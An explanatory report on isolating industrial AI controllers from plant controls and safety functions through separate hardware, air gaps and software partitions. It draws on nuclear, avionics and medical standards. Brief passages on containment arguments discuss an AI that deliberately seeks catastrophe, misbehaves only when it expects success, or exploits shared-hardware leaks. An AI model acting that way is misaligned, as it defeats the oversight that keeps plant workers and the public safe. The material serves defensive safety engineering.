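# Physical separation of AI from the systems it controls

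## What does it mean to separate an AI from the system it controls?

In industrial AI, physical separation means running an AI on different hardware from the controllers and safety functions of the equipment it helps to run. It is meant to limit how far a failure or hostile act of the AI can spread and how much harm it can do. It is relevant wherever a learned system influences physical equipment such as a chemical reactor, a pump station or a turbine. Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor or control such equipment operational technology, or OT. They had firm views about keeping parts of OT separate long before anyone wanted to add an AI.

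Adding AI to a control system used to be unusual. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, called direct process control by a learning system "novel" in guidance for chemical sites that predates the current wave of AI. Bye (2026) recalls in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that three years earlier nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power in the same sentence, and that now even regulators discuss how to use it. Advice for other infrastructure has changed similarly. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, explains how to add AI to operational technology, though it recommends limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop.

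In this report, "plant" means the physical equipment or process under control, whatever its size. "AI controller" means any learned system whose outputs change what the plant does or advise people to change it.

### The control loop

A control loop is a set of devices that keeps a physical quantity near a chosen value. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in a 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security as sensors, a controller and actuators working together on a physical process. A heated chemical vessel shows how these parts fit together (the figures are invented).

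The sensor is a thermometer in the vessel. It measures 76 °C and sends that reading to the controller, a small industrial computer. The controller holds a setpoint, the temperature it has to maintain, which at the moment is 80 °C. It subtracts the reading from the setpoint and works out from the difference how far to open a steam valve. The simplest rule for this is proportional control:

*u = u₀ + K(r − T)*

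Here *u* is the valve opening, *r* the setpoint, *T* the measured temperature, *u₀* a baseline opening and *K* a gain that engineers tune. With a baseline of 40% and a gain of 5 percentage points per degree, the valve opens to 60% when the vessel is 4 degrees too cold. The common PID controller adds a term for error that has built up over time and another for how fast the error is changing.

The steam valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the plant. More steam flows, the contents of the vessel warm up, the thermometer produces a new reading, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call the loop closed because the result of each action returns as the next measurement. A closed loop can correct for an unexpectedly cold batch of ingredients, but not for a badly chosen setpoint. If 80 °C is the wrong temperature for this batch, the controller will still hold the vessel at 80 °C.

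The setpoint has to come from a sensible source, such as an operator who types it in or another control loop. NIST notes that control loops are sometimes nested, with one loop's setpoint depending on another, and that their cycle times run from milliseconds to minutes. In the vessel example, the outer loop contains an AI that takes in data on ingredients, energy prices and past batches. Every ten minutes it sends the temperature controller a new setpoint between 70 and 90 °C, but it sends nothing to the valve.

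The vessel also has a high-temperature cut-off with its own thermometer, simple logic and valve on the steam line. At 110 °C it shuts off the steam, whatever the AI and the temperature controller are doing. The cut-off is therefore a safety function, which is a simple, assured mechanism that brings the plant to a safe state when some quantity crosses a limit.

An AI can also control equipment directly. Bye describes a chemical-industry case in which a trained agent controlled the level of a tank because a PID controller could not. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) puts the AI beside the old control logic and adds a monitor, which checks the state of the plant and selects which of the two will control the next cycle. An AI that only gives advice may also be part of the control loop. Bye includes in the loop every function that directly influences the state of the plant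 in real time, including human operators, and he would also include a system that gives operators live advice. If the vessel's operator types in whatever temperature the AI recommends, the AI is effectively controlling the temperature.

### Two boundaries

People who say that an AI is "separate from the plant" may mean either of two boundaries. The control boundary is between the AI and the plant's ordinary controllers (the temperature controller in the example). The safety boundary is between the AI and the safety function (the cut-off). A design can get one boundary right even if it gets the other badly wrong.

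Suppose the AI's computer has permission to rewrite the temperature controller's program but has no route to the cut-off. The control boundary is then nearly worthless. A malfunctioning AI could open the steam valve fully, but the cut-off would still stop the heating at 110 °C, and the company would lose a batch and some hours of production. Now suppose the AI can send the temperature controller only a setpoint, but it runs on the workstation from which engineers adjust the cut-off's limit. Although the control boundary looks sound, the safety boundary is compromised because the AI has a route to the cut-off. The staff may not notice until the vessel overheats and the cut-off does nothing because its limit has been changed to 300 °C.

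NIST records that, long before AI, designers of chemical plants kept safety systems physically and logically separate from the rest of the control system, with no network connection between them. Some modern products combine the two, partly so that the safety system can pass information to the control system. An AI added to a plant with such a product is therefore only as separate from the safety system as the vendor's design makes it.

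The control boundary matters more when a plant has no independent safety function. Winther and Fredriksen argue that where a plant has one, a badly behaved AI is mainly a reliability problem, because it sets off the safety function too often and the plant keeps stopping. To establish safety, the owner must show that the AI and its monitor cannot affect the safety function. Where there is no independent safety function, the plant has relied on the old control logic for safety, so the control boundary must also keep the plant safe. Winther and Fredriksen prefer an independent safety function but think relying on the control boundary is workable in many plants, provided that the process changes slowly enough for the old logic to take over in time.

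This is persuasive, but calling frequent shutdowns a "reliability problem" should not suggest that they are harmless. No safety function works every time, so each extra demand on it is another chance for it to fail. HSE accepts no claim better than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, for an ordinary control system. If the cut-off fails on one demand in a hundred, a control system that fails at that rate leads to uncontrolled overheating about once in 1,100 years. If an AI replaces that control system and pushes the vessel to its limit once a year, the figure becomes once in 100 years, even though the cut-off is unchanged and the safety boundary is intact.

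### Four kinds of separation

Even the nuclear industry, which takes separation seriously, uses inconsistent terms for it. The World Nuclear Association compared definitions used by 17 nuclear regulators and standards bodies and found 43 terms for 11 concepts. Most definitions of "separation" concerned physical separation, but the French regulator used "physical separation" only for barriers and "geographical separation" for distance, while the British regulator preferred "segregation". The association found no formal definition of "communications independence", a phrase control engineers commonly use.

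For an AI and a plant, four ideas need keeping apart:

- Different hardware: the AI runs on a computer that the plant's controllers and safety functions do not use.
- No network link: no connection carries data between the two systems, an arrangement known as an air gap.
- A software partition: the programs share a computer, and software on that computer enforces a boundary between them.
- Functional independence: one system goes on doing its job whatever the other does.

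The glossary of the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines "independent equipment" as equipment that can perform its function regardless of whether other equipment is running or has failed, and regardless of the effects of the event it is there to deal with. To meet this definition, the vessel's cut-off has to work both when the AI has crashed and when the vessel is overheating. A cut-off whose cable runs across the top of the vessel and melts at 105 °C meets only the first condition.

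Of the four, different hardware is the easiest to have without the other three. If the vessel's AI runs on a server in another building, but that server is connected to the plant network and the AI's account can change anything on it, including the cut-off's limit, the AI can still disable the cut-off.

An air gap can likewise be in the wrong place. A company might run the AI, the temperature controller and the cut-off as programs on one computer with no outside connection and describe its AI as air-gapped. The AI would be isolated from the internet, but it would share hardware with the cut-off, and without a partition there may be nothing separating the two. Even with a true air gap between the AI and the plant, the AI can still influence the plant through an operator who reads a temperature off its screen and types it into the controller.

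If the company adds a partition to that single computer, a fault in the AI program should no longer corrupt the cut-off program's memory or use up its processor time, though how far such partitions can be trusted is a separate question. A processor failure would still stop both programs.

Functional independence concerns what happens when something breaks, whereas hardware, links and partitions are features of how the system was built, which an inspector can check from drawings and configuration files. A system can have a network link and still be functionally independent. If the cut-off sends its status to the AI's log over a line that carries nothing back, the link does not impair the cut-off. Functional independence can also be missing where the other forms of separation look excellent. Suppose the cut-off has its own computer and no connection to the AI, but the designers saved money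 by having it share the temperature controller's thermometer. If the thermometer sticks at 78 °C, the controller keeps adding steam to reach 80 °C, the AI receives data showing a steady, slightly cool vessel, and the cut-off does not act because it is using the same false reading.

That stuck thermometer is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables two components that the designers had counted on to fail separately. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group named after a functional-safety standard, lists reducing such failures first among its reasons for separating safety systems from control systems. According to HSE's guidance, these failures can arise through shared power supplies, rooms, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and even staff. The guidance recommends both physical separation and different technology as defences, and neither replaces the other. Two computers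 in separate buildings will still fail together if both run the same faulty program.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe where an AI sits in a plant. The model sorts devices and networks by their distance from the physical process. The level descriptions below follow CISA's, and the last column shows where the vessel fits.

| Level | What it contains | In the vessel example |
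|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, steam valve |
| 1: local controllers | Devices that regulate a process automatically | Temperature controller |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and supervisory control for one process or line | Screen showing temperature and setpoint |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that schedule production and store plant data | Archive of past batches |
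| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate computers and decisions | Orders, energy purchasing |

Security staff can also use the model to segment a network, which means dividing it into zones and controlling the traffic between them. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so an office computer at level 4 should have no direct route to anything at levels 2, 1 or 0.

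CISA finds that predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that the plant has exported. The vessel's AI could sit at level 2 beside the operator's screen, at level 3 next to the archive, or off site in a supplier's data centre. Moving it up the levels lengthens the path from the AI to the steam valve and adds crossings that somebody can guard. But a setpoint of 90 °C has the same effect on the vessel from level 5 as from level 2 if every crossing lets it through.

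The levels are a limited guide to separation. They are defined by role, not by machine, so programs from two levels may well share a computer. Some modern level 1 controllers already run small pre-trained models on board, which puts the control boundary inside a single device. CISA's list also has no separate level for safety functions, so the levels are a better guide to the control boundary than to the safety boundary.

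### What containment claims

Suppose the AI can send the plant only one number at a time, a temperature setpoint, and the temperature controller rejects any setpoint outside 70 to 90 °C. Whatever goes wrong inside the AI, the plant will then receive only setpoints within that range. An engineer can work out the worst possible sequence of those setpoints, and what it would do to the vessel, without understanding the AI.

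Separation appeals to people who have to sign off on safety because they may be able to trust the surrounding architecture instead of the AI component. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), suggests this may be possible if conventional systems limit the AI's inputs and outputs. The regulators wanted this because they knew of no method for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail.

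The claim depends heavily on the word "only". If the AI can also rewrite the controller's program, the range check doesn't constrain it. Separation is meant to close off such other paths, so that the AI can affect only the few things it is supposed to affect. It is hard to show that no other paths remain. Bye asks when a system is really confined, by what criteria, and whether there are hidden links, and he suspects there is no fixed answer.

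Even where the list is complete, containment limits what a bad AI can reach but does not make its decisions good. If a batch spoils above 85 °C and the AI keeps requesting 90 °C, even a perfectly separated AI will ruin every batch while staying within its permitted range and never triggering the cut-off. The three regulators give a more serious example, in which an AI that controls nothing analyses maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and identifies tasks that the staff could skip. If its advice is poor and the staff follow it, the turbine trips more often, the reactor trips with it, and each trip places another demand on the reactor's safety systems.

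## Why would separate hardware limit the harm an AI can cause?

Nobody can yet show that an AI controller fails rarely enough for a dangerous plant to depend on it alone. The plant's safety therefore has to depend on something else, such as the vessel's cut-off, and operators can rely on the cut-off only if a failure of the AI cannot disable it. Running the AI and the cut-off on separate hardware removes many of the ways that could happen.

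### What testing can show

The obvious way to show that an AI is safe is to run it for a long time and see whether anything goes wrong. Suppose the vessel's owner does this for *T* hours (*T* is now a time, not a temperature) without one dangerous failure. If such failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of a clean record is e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, a statistician sets that chance to 5%:

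*e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T*

If a test runs for *T* hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*T* per hour, because any higher rate would have had a better than 95% chance of producing a failure. To bring that bound down to one failure in ten million hours, the owner needs 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years.

Some industries need lower failure rates than that. One software architect interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours in driver-assistance systems. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, by the safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), gives the limit for catastrophic failures in airliners as about one in a billion hours.

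| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours (the best HSE accepts for an ordinary control system) | 300,000 | 34 |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 1 in 100 million hours (driver assistance) | 300 million | 34,000 |
| 1 in a billion hours (airliners) | 3 billion | 340,000 |

Bloomfield and Rushby give a smaller figure for airliners, around 115,000 years, because they require less confidence. Their rule is that a system that has run for *n* hours without failure has, with no other information, about a 50% chance of running another *n* hours without failure.

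Testing 1,000 identical vessels at once would cut the testing time from 3,400 years to about 3.4. But the bound also assumes that the test conditions match real use, that somebody correctly judges every result, and that the future resembles the past. Retraining the AI breaks the last assumption. If the owner retrains it every month and treats each version as new, no version accumulates more than about 730 hours of testing, and a month without failures can only support a claim of at most one failure every ten days.

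Nobody tests airliner software for 115,000 years, so engineers must also gain confidence in it by studying its design. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if this work makes engineers 95% confident that a program contains no faults, *n* hours without failure make a further 10*n* likely. A new system that has to run for 100,000 hours without failure in its first year of service would need only 10,000 hours of testing, and each year's experience would support the claim that it will run without failure the next year.

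An AI controller's behaviour comes from training, which may set millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read those weights and explain why the output will be acceptable for every batch. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) conclude that testing alone cannot provide any significant assurance of safety for most AI systems. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems*, a research plan that the consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR in March 2026, leaves failure frequency out of its risk table because it may be hard to determine, and lists the limits of testing among the subjects that still need research.

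### Letting simpler parts carry the risk

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting as little trust as possible in the AI and surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can assure by conventional methods. They call this the "dependability perspective", in contrast to the "trustworthiness perspective", which tries to assure the AI itself through training, fine-tuning and internal guardrails. They also describe the contrast in Winther and Fredriksen's terms, as "safe use of AI" versus "safe AI". They would treat the AI as an untrusted black box, check it from outside, and have governments require or encourage partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly where the risk is high. The approach predates modern AI, and engineers have long used it for off-the-shelf software whose origins they could not vouch for.

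In the vessel example, the separate cut-off reduces the testing the AI needs a hundredfold. Suppose the owner wants uncontrolled overheating no more than once in 1,000 years. If everything depends on the AI, the owner needs 3,000 failure-free years of testing. With a cut-off that fails on one demand in a hundred, the AI may push the vessel to its limit once in ten years. The owner can demonstrate that with 30 failure-free years, or one year on 30 identical vessels. Demonstrating the cut-off's failure rate takes about 300 successful trips in a row. A technician can produce those in a week or two by repeatedly heating its thermometer past 110 °C, and an engineer can check its logic on paper.

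This multiplication is valid only if the cut-off fails independently of the AI. Suppose the two share a computer, and one in twenty of the AI's dangerous failures also freezes the cut-off. The vessel then overheats about once in 170 years. A cut-off ten times as reliable would improve that only to about once in 200 years, because nearly all the remaining accidents would come from failures that freeze the cut-off. Separate hardware keeps the AI from freezing the cut-off through a shared computer, so it can prevent more accidents than a much more reliable cut-off would. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "fault containment region" for a part of a system that keeps its faults from spreading to the rest.

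The 2025 paper ends by urging people to "stop trying to align AI models". This goes too far, because the vessel calculation still depends on an AI that rarely pushes the vessel to its limit. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call internal tuning welcome and necessary, but insufficient. That position is easier to defend.

### What nuclear regulators have said

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC reach much the same conclusion from established nuclear practice. They want designers to use the simplest technology that will do the job, and suggest placing the simplest possible equipment alongside an AI to stop its unknown failures from causing harm. They say the principles of diversity, redundancy, separation and segregation are also likely to remain applicable to AI. The aim is to have several independent layers of defence, so that safety never depends wholly on one. They think using AI would be very hard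 to justify if its failure could have severe consequences that conventional equipment cannot prevent.

They think designers still need to study the AI even when the architecture is good. An AI may fail, and its failure may spread, in unexpected ways, so designers need to know something about both before they rely on other components to limit the damage. Their paper is advisory, and a disclaimer at the front describes it as neither requirements nor guidance.

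Later texts add detail to these principles but don't set a rule about where an AI must run. Adelard finds AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessment, and advises the industry to start with less critical systems and with AI that has at most limited control. An owner who claims that an AI has no impact on safety functions would have to support the claim with what Adelard calls an argument for non-interference. Adelard places the nuclear industry in the early stages of the plan's first phase, and expects regulators to accept AI in low-integrity applications only in the second phase.

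ONR (2026) also published findings from an exercise in which more than 20 people from ten organisations worked through four industry examples, but says these are not a formal regulatory position. In the United States, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and in October 2024 found them generally sufficient for AI. The NRC's website still presented the three-country paper in November 2026. The agency's newer joint work with France and Germany is about using language processing in regulatory oversight, which has little bearing on plant control.

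A design from outside the nuclear industry shows what a non-interference argument might look like. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI that predicts how hydrogen will spread and gives the result to control-room operators. The AI is independent of the safety function, so a fault in its monitoring should not affect the system's overall safety. A wrong prediction might still mislead the operators, and Adelard warns that a purely advisory AI can pose a high risk if people use its advice for critical decisions.

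### The two premises of an isolation argument

So far the AI has been a component that sometimes fails. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, considered something worse, an AI that looks for the best available way to cause a catastrophe. They wrote about advanced AI in general, not about industrial plants, but their early account of isolation is useful because it sets out what the owner of a separated system has to prove. There are two premises:

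- The AI can influence the world only through a small number of intended channels.
- The AI cannot cause an unacceptable outcome by acting through those channels.

Their example is an air-gapped AI that can interact only with a few trusted developers. They rate the argument as strong and practical but poor at scaling to very powerful AI, because most intellectual work requires contact with the world. Isolation has one advantage over testing, which is that the argument for it does not depend on the AI's good behaviour, although somebody still has to establish what the AI can do. The 3/*T* bound used in testing assumes that failures occur at a steady rate, so a clean record is poor evidence about an AI that misbehaves only when it expects to succeed.

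Separate hardware leaves fewer channels through which an AI can affect the system it controls. An AI on its own computer cannot overwrite a temperature controller's memory, use up its processor time or crash its operating system. It can still affect the controller through cables, network connections, shared power supplies and people who read its output. An engineer can list most of these channels and close or restrict them one at a time. If the AI and the controller shared a computer, the list would also have to include every fault in the operating system and the processor that might let one program affect another.

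Whether the premise about outcomes holds depends on the plant and on what the channels carry. In an eight-hour shift, the vessel's AI sends 48 setpoints. Even if it can choose only whole degrees from 70 to 90 °C, there are about 10⁶³ possible sequences, too many to test. But if hotter is always worse for this batch, a chemist only needs to work out what happens at a steady 90 °C. If repeated heating and cooling could crack the vessel, an engineer needs to do a second calculation. Neither answer depends on where the AI's computer is. If the AI sends an operator written advice instead of a number, there is no maximum value to check.

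An owner can therefore spend heavily on separate hardware and still have only half of the argument.

### Practical gains

Separation also has everyday benefits, which may persuade plant owners sooner than arguments about catastrophe. The simplest is fault isolation. If the AI program leaks memory until its computer stops, the temperature controller keeps running on its own hardware and can hold the last setpoint it received. Faults also become easier to trace. The three regulators say that modular design in general lets engineers track a problem to one module without disturbing the rest.

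Separate hardware also leaves less to certify. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual practice as separating the parts that deal with hazards from the parts that do the system's general work, so that the parts needing the most assurance stay small and simple. For the vessel, those parts are a thermometer, some logic and a valve. The owner must also assure whatever keeps the AI away from them, which reduces the saving. Routine functions such as logging may also belong on the protected side, since investigators will need the logs after an accident.

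The owner can also unplug or replace the AI. AI systems may need more frequent maintenance than conventional software, because a plant's data gradually drift away from the data used in training. If the AI and the cut-off shared a computer, the owner might have to check that the cut-off still works after every update to the AI. With separate hardware, the owner still has to check that the new version doesn't push the vessel to its limit more often, but doesn't need to have the cut-off approved again. Unplugging the AI is only practical if the plant can run without it, so somebody has to maintain the conventional controls and remember how to use them.

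Some practitioners already think this way. A design owner at a renewable energy provider told Bosch and colleagues, "Don't mention it's AI; box it in and prove it". The study is weak evidence of how common this attitude is, because it included only 18 interviews, mostly about generative AI in software engineering. But a driver-assistance architect in the same study said that the field lacks the tools to build an assurance case at all.

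### When the AI itself has to be safe

The argument for separation is weakest for self-driving cars. The vessel's cut-off works because a thermometer can detect danger, but a car has no equivalent instrument for detecting a pedestrian about to step into the road. Any component that checks the car's driving has to locate other road users, which usually requires machine learning. On this view, engineers have to make the AI's perception safe, because a separate computer would only repeat its mistakes.

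In 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never established where she was heading. A braking system on entirely separate hardware would have had the same problem if it had relied on the same classifications.

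One partial solution is to change the task. A shuttle bus on its own isolated track does not need to recognise pedestrians, and a conventional navigation system can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted block of airspace. For ordinary roads, one option is simple emergency braking, which needs a much cruder picture of the surroundings. This protection is limited, however. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections.

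Another option is to add a second perception system with a different design and different training data. If each system failed once in 10,000 demands and the failures were independent, both would fail on the same demand only once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no feasible way to verify that independence, and some scenes are hard for every system to interpret. They accept that such cases require some trust in the AI itself as well as protection around it.

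This is a serious limit on separation, but it affects many industrial plants less because conventional sensors can measure temperature, pressure and level. A factory that relies on an AI camera to stop a press when a worker comes too close has the same problem as the car, but could avoid it by putting a fence around the press and a switch on the gate.

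## Can software partitions on one computer do the same job?

Software partitions can do much of the job of separate hardware, and regulators and standards bodies accept them in aircraft, cars and medical devices. But partitions don't help when the computer itself fails, and an AI can still slow down other programs through the hardware they share.

Aircraft designers faced this choice decades ago. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, describes airliners in which the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system each had their own computers, so that a fault in one rarely spread to another. A large airliner could need as many as 50 processors for its main functions. Designers wanted to run several functions on one shared computer without losing this protection against spreading faults. Rushby proposed as a "gold standard" that the shared computer should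 be as good at containing faults as an ideal system in which every function has its own processor and communication lines.

### How a partition works

Suppose the vessel's AI and its temperature controller run on the same computer. A small privileged program, the kernel, gives each its own area of memory. It records these areas in tables held by the memory management unit, a part of the processor that checks every attempt to read or write. If a bug makes the AI try to write to the address where the controller keeps its setpoint, the hardware blocks the write. The AI cannot change the tables, because the processor lets only the kernel change them.

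Rushby calls this spatial partitioning. It also covers devices, so the AI's partition must not be able to command the steam valve. He attributes the loss of the Phobos 1 spacecraft to a failure of spatial partitioning, in which data from a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function.

Temporal partitioning protects the controller's access to the processor. The kernel might give the controller the first 20 milliseconds of every 100 and the AI the rest. When the AI's slot ends, a hardware timer interrupts it. The kernel then saves the AI's working values, loads the controller's and resumes the controller where it stopped. An AI stuck in an endless loop therefore wastes only its own 80 milliseconds.

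If both kinds of partitioning work, the controller behaves the same way whether the AI's partition is busy, faulty or empty. Engineers can then test the controller alone, and the owner can retrain the AI every month without retesting the controller's software. On a processor with several cores, however, the AI and the controller can run at the same time. Even if each has its own core, the cores still compete for other parts of the chip.

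### What the standards accept

Engineers use several terms for partitioning that refer to different things. A separation kernel does little except keep partitions apart, so it is small enough to check thoroughly. A hypervisor lets several operating systems share a computer. ARINC 653 is an avionics standard for the interface between partitioned programs and the operating system. The goal is "freedom from interference", a phrase from the car-safety standard ISO 26262, which means that faults in less critical software cannot make more critical software fail.

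Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for avionics, quotes a warning that complying with the ARINC 653 standard does not ensure robust partitioning. The company also points out that the standard dates from the era of single-core processors.

*Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, covers newer chips that have several cores. Partitioning counts as robust only if no program can contaminate another's code or data, or use more than its share of memory, processor time or other resources, whatever the other cores are doing. A manufacturer that demonstrates this may test each program separately. Otherwise it must deal with each source of interference or test the programs together on the real chip. The software that enforces the partitions needs at least as much assurance as the most critical program it protects. The circular does not cover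 systems that move running programs between cores. It is advisory, as is its European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022).

Medical devices have a similarly flexible rule. The 2015 amendment to IEC 62304, *Medical device software*, requires makers of the highest-risk software to identify any segregation needed to control risk and explain how they will make it effective. It gives separate processors with no shared resources as an example, and allows other means if the software's architecture can ensure that they work. LDRA's *How software segregation minimizes the impact of AI/ML on safety-critical software* quotes the amended text as permitting "any mechanism that prevents one SOFTWARE ITEM from negatively affecting another".

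This freedom leaves the manufacturer to prove that its segregation works. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, says a separate processor and memory are usually enough, but segregation on a shared processor is harder to justify. In its example, one component calculates a radiation dose and another checks it. The checker protects the patient from a wrong dose, but if a malformed value can crash the checker, the segregation has failed. The institute also says that manufacturers need independent hardware to lower the safety class of a whole software system. The amendment is less strict, because independent software and health-care procedures outside the system can also justify a lower class.

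According to *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026), engineers assign all safety functions on a shared computer the highest safety level any of them needs, unless they can guarantee that the functions are independent. If the vessel's AI and cut-off shared a computer and engineers could not guarantee that a partition kept them independent, the owner would have to assure the AI to the cut-off's level, which nobody yet knows how to do.

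### What partitions still share

Even well-partitioned programs depend on common hardware, and on whatever software enforces the partition.

| Shared part | How the AI can affect the control program |
|---|---|
| Cache, a small fast memory close to the processor | The AI's data displace the control program's data, which the processor must then fetch again from slower memory |
| Memory bandwidth | The AI's traffic fills the path to main memory, and the control program waits |
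| AI accelerator and its driver | A long AI job occupies the accelerator, or a driver fault crashes the operating system |
| Power supply | A failure stops both programs |
| Clock | A clock fault stops both programs, and heat from the AI's work can make the computer slow its clock |
| Kernel or hypervisor | A bug or wrong setting opens the boundary, or a crash stops everything |

Some of these routes are hard to spot. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues, 2026) maps the shared parts of a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. Each of its four cores has a private cache, but anything in a private cache must also be in a larger cache that all four cores share. When one core's data push an item out of the shared cache, the item can also disappear from another core's private cache, so a program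 can suffer cache interference even when it has a core to itself.

An accelerator may not let an urgent task interrupt a slow one. *Enabling Mixed criticality applications for the Versal AI-Engines* (2026) reports this limitation in an AMD chip intended for demanding real-time work. If a control task needs the same accelerator as the AI, it may have to wait for the AI's job to finish, even when the kernel divides processor time perfectly.

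The memory management unit can itself fail. Rushby warns that if radiation or another disturbance flips one bit in the unit's tables, one partition's reads and writes may repeatedly go to another partition's memory. He suggests making the unit fault-tolerant, or using a simpler one that checks addresses without translating them.

Shared hardware can also leak information. Programs that use the same cache affect each other's speed, so one program may be able to infer something about another's activity by timing its own work. Old values can also remain in a processor's registers after a switch between partitions. Rushby notes that safety engineers can sometimes tolerate this, but security engineers cannot, because those values carry information. For the vessel, leaking the cut-off's 110 °C limit would do no harm, but leaking the password for changing that limit could be disastrous. For powerful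 AI that might exploit such weaknesses, *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes dedicated isolation hardware backed by physical disconnection.

### How an AI can make a control task late

An AI can delay a control task without accessing the task's data or running on the same processor cores. Zhang and Ma (2026) showed this in *Ripple* using an Nvidia DGX Spark, a compact computer whose main processor and graphics processor (GPU) share one memory. They ran typical robot tasks, such as mapping nearby obstacles and estimating distances from camera images, on the main processor. When a language model generated text on the GPU, the robot tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. On a server whose GPU had its own memory, the language model did not slow them.

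Consider a robot that has to update its obstacle map within 60 milliseconds of each scan (the robot's figures are invented). Alone, the task takes 40 milliseconds, which leaves a comfortable margin. With the language model running, it takes:

*40 × 1.7 = 68 milliseconds, or 40 × 2.5 = 100 milliseconds*

The task misses its deadline in both cases. If the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, it travels 6 centimetres during a normal update and 15 centimetres during the slowest one. To meet the deadline at the worst slowdown, the task would have to finish in 24 milliseconds when running alone.

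The delay comes from the amount of data the language model reads. One model that Zhang and Ma tested moves about 15 gigabytes to produce a single token (a word or part of a word), while the robot tasks move at most 1.6 gigabytes per update. The GPU can keep thousands of memory requests waiting at once, so the main processor's few urgent requests get stuck among them.

Simple remedies did not work well. Cutting the number of active GPU units from 48 to 8 barely changed the slowdown. Pausing the AI whenever a robot task was active still left a miss rate of 84.8% in one test, because the pause took effect only after the model had finished its current pass. One pass of the smaller language model took about 70 milliseconds, longer than the deadline in the example.

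Zhang and Ma's own scheduler splits the AI's work into small pieces and starts a piece only if the robot tasks have enough time to spare. It kept missed deadlines below 2% for every task in every combination they tested. That is a good result for an obstacle map, which can tolerate an occasional late update. But it would be inadequate for an emergency stop, because at ten updates a second, a 2% miss rate means one late update every five seconds.

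The vessel is much less sensitive to these delays because its temperature changes over minutes. Its controller could run 60 milliseconds late without any visible effect. Memory contention is therefore a poor reason to give a slow chemical process a second computer, though it is a good reason to give one to a fast robot.

### What each approach costs

Separate computers cost more to buy and install, and Rushby notes that each one also adds weight, takes up space and needs power, cooling and maintenance. Partitioning avoids much of this but requires more analysis. For a critical aircraft function, the manufacturer has to find how programs on a particular chip can interfere with each other, choose countermeasures and verify them. The FAA warns that simulations are less reliable than tests on the actual chip, because the interference depends on the chip's proprietary internal workings.

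Which option is cheaper depends heavily on how many copies the manufacturer will sell. Suppose a second computer costs $500 and a convincing partition analysis costs $5 million. For a million cars, the extra computers cost $500 million, while the analysis costs $5 per car. For a single chemical vessel, the second computer is much cheaper. A plant owner could still buy a partitioned controller whose supplier had spread the cost of the analysis over many customers, but would need to check that the supplier's evidence covered a workload as heavy as the AI's.

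Programs on one computer can also exchange data quickly through shared memory, while separate computers need a cable or network. The difference does not matter for a setpoint that changes every ten minutes, but it may matter for a robot joint whose controller runs 1,000 times a second, because a message to another computer and back has to fit within one millisecond. A shared computer may be faster on average but less predictable. Rushby reported in 1999 that a processor's worst-case timing was already often twice its average.

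Rushby also argued that separation could make aircraft less safe. The autopilot controlled pitch and the autothrottle controlled engine thrust, but no higher-level system coordinated them, so they could work against each other in turbulence. Designers kept adding operating modes to compensate, which confused pilots and contributed to accidents. The warning is fair, although the underlying mistake was dividing one control problem between two functions. Two computers can coordinate their actions if designers make one of them responsible for the whole task.

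### Two computers in one body

In a robot or car, separation usually means putting two computers inside the same body. They may share a battery, a cooling system and a wiring harness, and a collision can destroy both.

Many robots do not have even this much separation. *Jiao* (2026) describes conventional robot software that runs motor control, perception and the user interface in shared memory, although motor control has strict deadlines and the user interface has none. It instead uses a hypervisor to assign fixed cores, memory and devices to each partition at start-up. This made the timing of a control loop running 1,000 times a second much steadier, with fewer extreme delays.

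Vehicle designers face a similar choice when they add entertainment and driver-assistance software. According to *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026), separate hardware simplifies the safety and security arguments but adds weight and cost. Partitions on shared hardware are cheaper, but an attacker who escapes from the entertainment partition may reach the driving functions.

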